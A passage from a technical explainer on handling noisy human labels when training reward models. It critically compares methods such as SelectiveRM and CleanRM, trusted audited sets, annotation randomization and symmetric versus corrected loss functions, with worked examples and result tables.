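Real filters have to guess the majority from similar examples. SelectiveRM, from a paper by Pan and colleagues, does this for labels on single responses. It uses optimal transport to match the distribution of recorded labels to that of the model's current predictions with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching a label to a prediction is larger if the two disagree or if they belong to dissimilar responses. Matching a label therefore incurs a large penalty if the predictions for similar responses contradict it.

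SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the data, leaves out the labels that match worst, and trains the model on the rest. It repeats the matching in every iteration because the model's predictions change. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags. On HH-RLHF, this would discard 39% of the labels, although Cleanlab could flag that many even if annotators had made no mistakes.

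Instance-dependent noise motivates the paper, but the experiments flip labels at a fixed rate for each class. In the main comparison, 20% of the labels in each class are wrong. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the predictions explain. ILDE is the strongest of 15 competing methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
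| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Transport without filtering | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Filtering without similarity | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Filtering matches ILDE even when it ignores similarity. This is unsurprising, because under such noise a label that contradicts the general pattern is probably wrong. The effect on chatbots was small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

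SelectiveRM's theoretical guarantee is also weak. It bounds the clean risk only on the labels that SelectiveRM keeps, and it does not prove that these contain fewer errors. The proof requires a bounded loss that obeys the triangle inequality, but the experiments use binary cross-entropy, which has neither property.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle if wrong labels follow a consistent pattern. The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* also reports that filters can do considerably worse when label errors depend on the example. In the earlier example, with flip rates of 0.7 on a fifth of the pairs and 0.1 on the rest, even removing every minority label would lower the share of wrong labels only from 22% to 16%.

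### A small trusted set

Of these sources, only verified answers can reveal a flip rate above one half. If experts check a sample of fluent technical answers and find that 70% of the original labels are wrong, the developer can reverse the labels for similar pairs. This works only if the experts are right and the developer can recognise similar pairs.

Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, combine a large noisy dataset with a small audited one. Each audited example has both its original label and an expert's, so the errors are directly visible. The method estimates flip rates from the small set and the probability of each recorded label from the large one. If ε₁ is the flip rate for choices of the first response and ε₂ the rate for choices of the second, most clean labels favour the first response exactly when its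 recorded share exceeds

½ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/2.

In the earlier pair, 60% of attentive annotators prefer the short response. A length bias flips 40% of the choices for the short response and 10% of the choices for the long one, so the short response wins only 40% of recorded comparisons. This is above the threshold of 35%, so the method correctly identifies the short response as better, which no change of loss could have done.

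Zhu, Zhang and Ren add a safety margin around the threshold to allow for estimation error. Examples inside the margin go to experts or receive provisional labels that the method redraws during training. The two flip rates must sum to less than 1 for every example, and they must depend on content in the same way in both datasets. An audit of easy pairs alone would provide little information about hard ones. The team's real-world test used chest X-rays, so it is not evidence about preference data.

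CleanRM, the later method by Pan and colleagues, brings a trusted set to reward modelling, again with labels on single responses. It works in two stages:

1. A network estimates two flip rates for each response: μ for good responses labelled bad, and ν for bad responses labelled good. It converts each recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, into (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). Optimal transport then compares these values with the clean labels of similar responses, and training adjusts the rates to make the match cheaper.
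2. A reward model trains on the noisy labels with a loss that corrects for the estimated rates. If the rates are exact, the expected loss equals the clean loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, had described such corrections for noise that depends only on the class.

In these experiments, unlike the SelectiveRM ones, errors depended on the response. The team trained a separate model on clean labels and used its predictions to set each response's flip rates. CleanRM and eight of the 20 methods it was compared with also received clean labels for 5% of the training data. The table gives R² for the main methods.

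| Method | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | no | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Aydın and colleagues | no | 0.258 | 0.443 | 0.757 |
| SelectiveRM | no | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, the best competitor | yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one shared flip rate | yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

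The value on HelpSteer without protection is negative, so predicting the average label for every response would have been more accurate. CleanRM with one shared flip rate does worse than several methods that had no clean labels, so the gain comes largely from letting the rate vary. CleanRM also led to safer chatbots. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of safe responses on HarmBench from 66.5% to 79.4%, compared with 74.9% for TrainRef.

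These results do not show that CleanRM finds the true flip rates. Pan and colleagues offer a theorem that it does, but the theorem requires more than their clean set provides. Suppose half of a group of similar responses are good, and annotators mislabel 40% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Half of the recorded labels are still positive, so estimated rates of zero match the clean labels perfectly. The true rates convert the recorded labels into 3 and −2, which are a poor match for the clean values of 1 and 0. The wrong rates therefore score better in the first stage.

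The problem arises because CleanRM's clean examples come without their original noisy labels. An audited set like that of Zhu, Zhang and Ren has both the original and the corrected labels, so the 40% error rate would be obvious. A developer who pays experts to check labels should therefore keep the originals.

The comparison also lacks a reward model trained only on the clean labels. On HelpSteer, 5% of the data is fewer than 2,000 examples, but that might be enough for a good result because all methods start from an existing reward model. Pan and colleagues leave preference pairs to future work. With pairs, swapping the two responses should also swap the two estimated rates, a constraint that single responses do not have.

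### Changing how annotators choose

Randomization during data collection can prevent some of the unevenness. Randomizing positions, as described earlier, spreads a constant position bias evenly over all pairs. Assigning annotators at random does the same for differences in how careful they are. Suppose one annotator errs 5% of the time and another 35%. If the first labels only code and the second only conversations, the weights are 0.9 and 0.3. If each pair goes to either annotator at random, every pair has a flip rate of 20% and a weight of 0.6, and the original guarantee applies. This works only if each annotator's error rate is the same for every pair, so it does not even out errors caused by content.

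Letting annotators declare ties can remove errors caused by guessing. Suppose that, for one kind of comparison, annotators recognise the better response 20% of the time and otherwise guess. If they are forced to choose, the flip rate is 0.40 and each pair has a weight of 0.2. If they can declare a tie and the developer drops those answers, the remaining fifth of the labels are all correct. The total weight of such pairs is still 0.2 of what it would be if every pair had a correct label, so dropping ties does not by itself make all kinds of pairs count equally.

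However, the share of ties now gives the correction weight, which is 5, and the corrected estimate's variance per comparison falls from 24 to 4 because no wrong labels receive the large weight. The benefit depends on annotators admitting that they can't tell. An annotator who confidently prefers a false answer will not declare a tie.

Experts can help with confident mistakes if the developer sends them the right pairs. In the three-response example, suppose experts label A–B and A–C with a 10% error rate. The weights become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and even the unhinged loss ranks the responses correctly without reweighting.

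Sending experts only the pairs that annotators disagree on misses most of the pairs whose labels are most often wrong. Three annotators split on 63% of pairs with a flip rate of 0.7, so this rule would catch many of those. At a flip rate of 0.95, they split on only 14%, the same as at 0.05. Experts should therefore also label some randomly chosen pairs, including unanimous ones.

### Whether symmetry still matters

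With exact flip rates, the guarantee no longer depends on a symmetric loss. For a recorded label with margin z, the corrected logistic loss is

log(1 + e^(−z)) − z · ε/(1 − 2ε).

The corrected logistic loss is convex, and its expected value equals the clean logistic loss. If clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, it also recovers the true reward gaps, which no symmetric loss can do. A developer who trusts the estimated error rates therefore has good reason to prefer it.

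A symmetric loss is safer when the rates are uncertain. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer the first response, and the true flip rate is 0.45, so 53% of recorded labels favour that response. If the developer estimates the rate as 0.49, the corrected logistic loss treats the clean share as

(0.53 − 0.49) / (1 − 2 × 0.49) = 2,

or 200%. No reward gap corresponds to such a probability, so the loss has no minimum and keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Under the sigmoid loss, the same mistake makes the pair count five times too much, but the loss stays bounded and still favours the right response.

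Memorisation is another reason to keep the loss bounded. Correction gives the most weight to the labels most likely to be wrong. At a flip rate of 0.45, a network that memorises a label can lower its corrected logistic loss by about 4.5 for each unit it adds to the margin, without limit, whether or not the label is correct. The weighted sigmoid loss can fall by at most 10 at the same flip rate. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) found that loss correction tends to help on examples that occur often but fails with substantial probability on rare ones. Most preference pairs occur only once.

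Neither CleanRM nor SelectiveRM was compared with a sigmoid, ramp or unhinged loss. The closest competitor in both papers is ε-Softmax, which pushes the model's output probabilities towards 0 or 1. The penalties for the two labels then sum to nearly the same number for every example, much as under a symmetric loss. In the CleanRM experiments on HelpSteer, ε-Softmax reached an R² of 0.244, compared with −0.187 for the unprotected model and 0.343 for CleanRM. This suggests that near-symmetry provides much of the benefit without flip rates, and that estimating those rates provides further benefit. Using a sigmoid loss in CleanRM's second stage would test whether the two benefits are additive.
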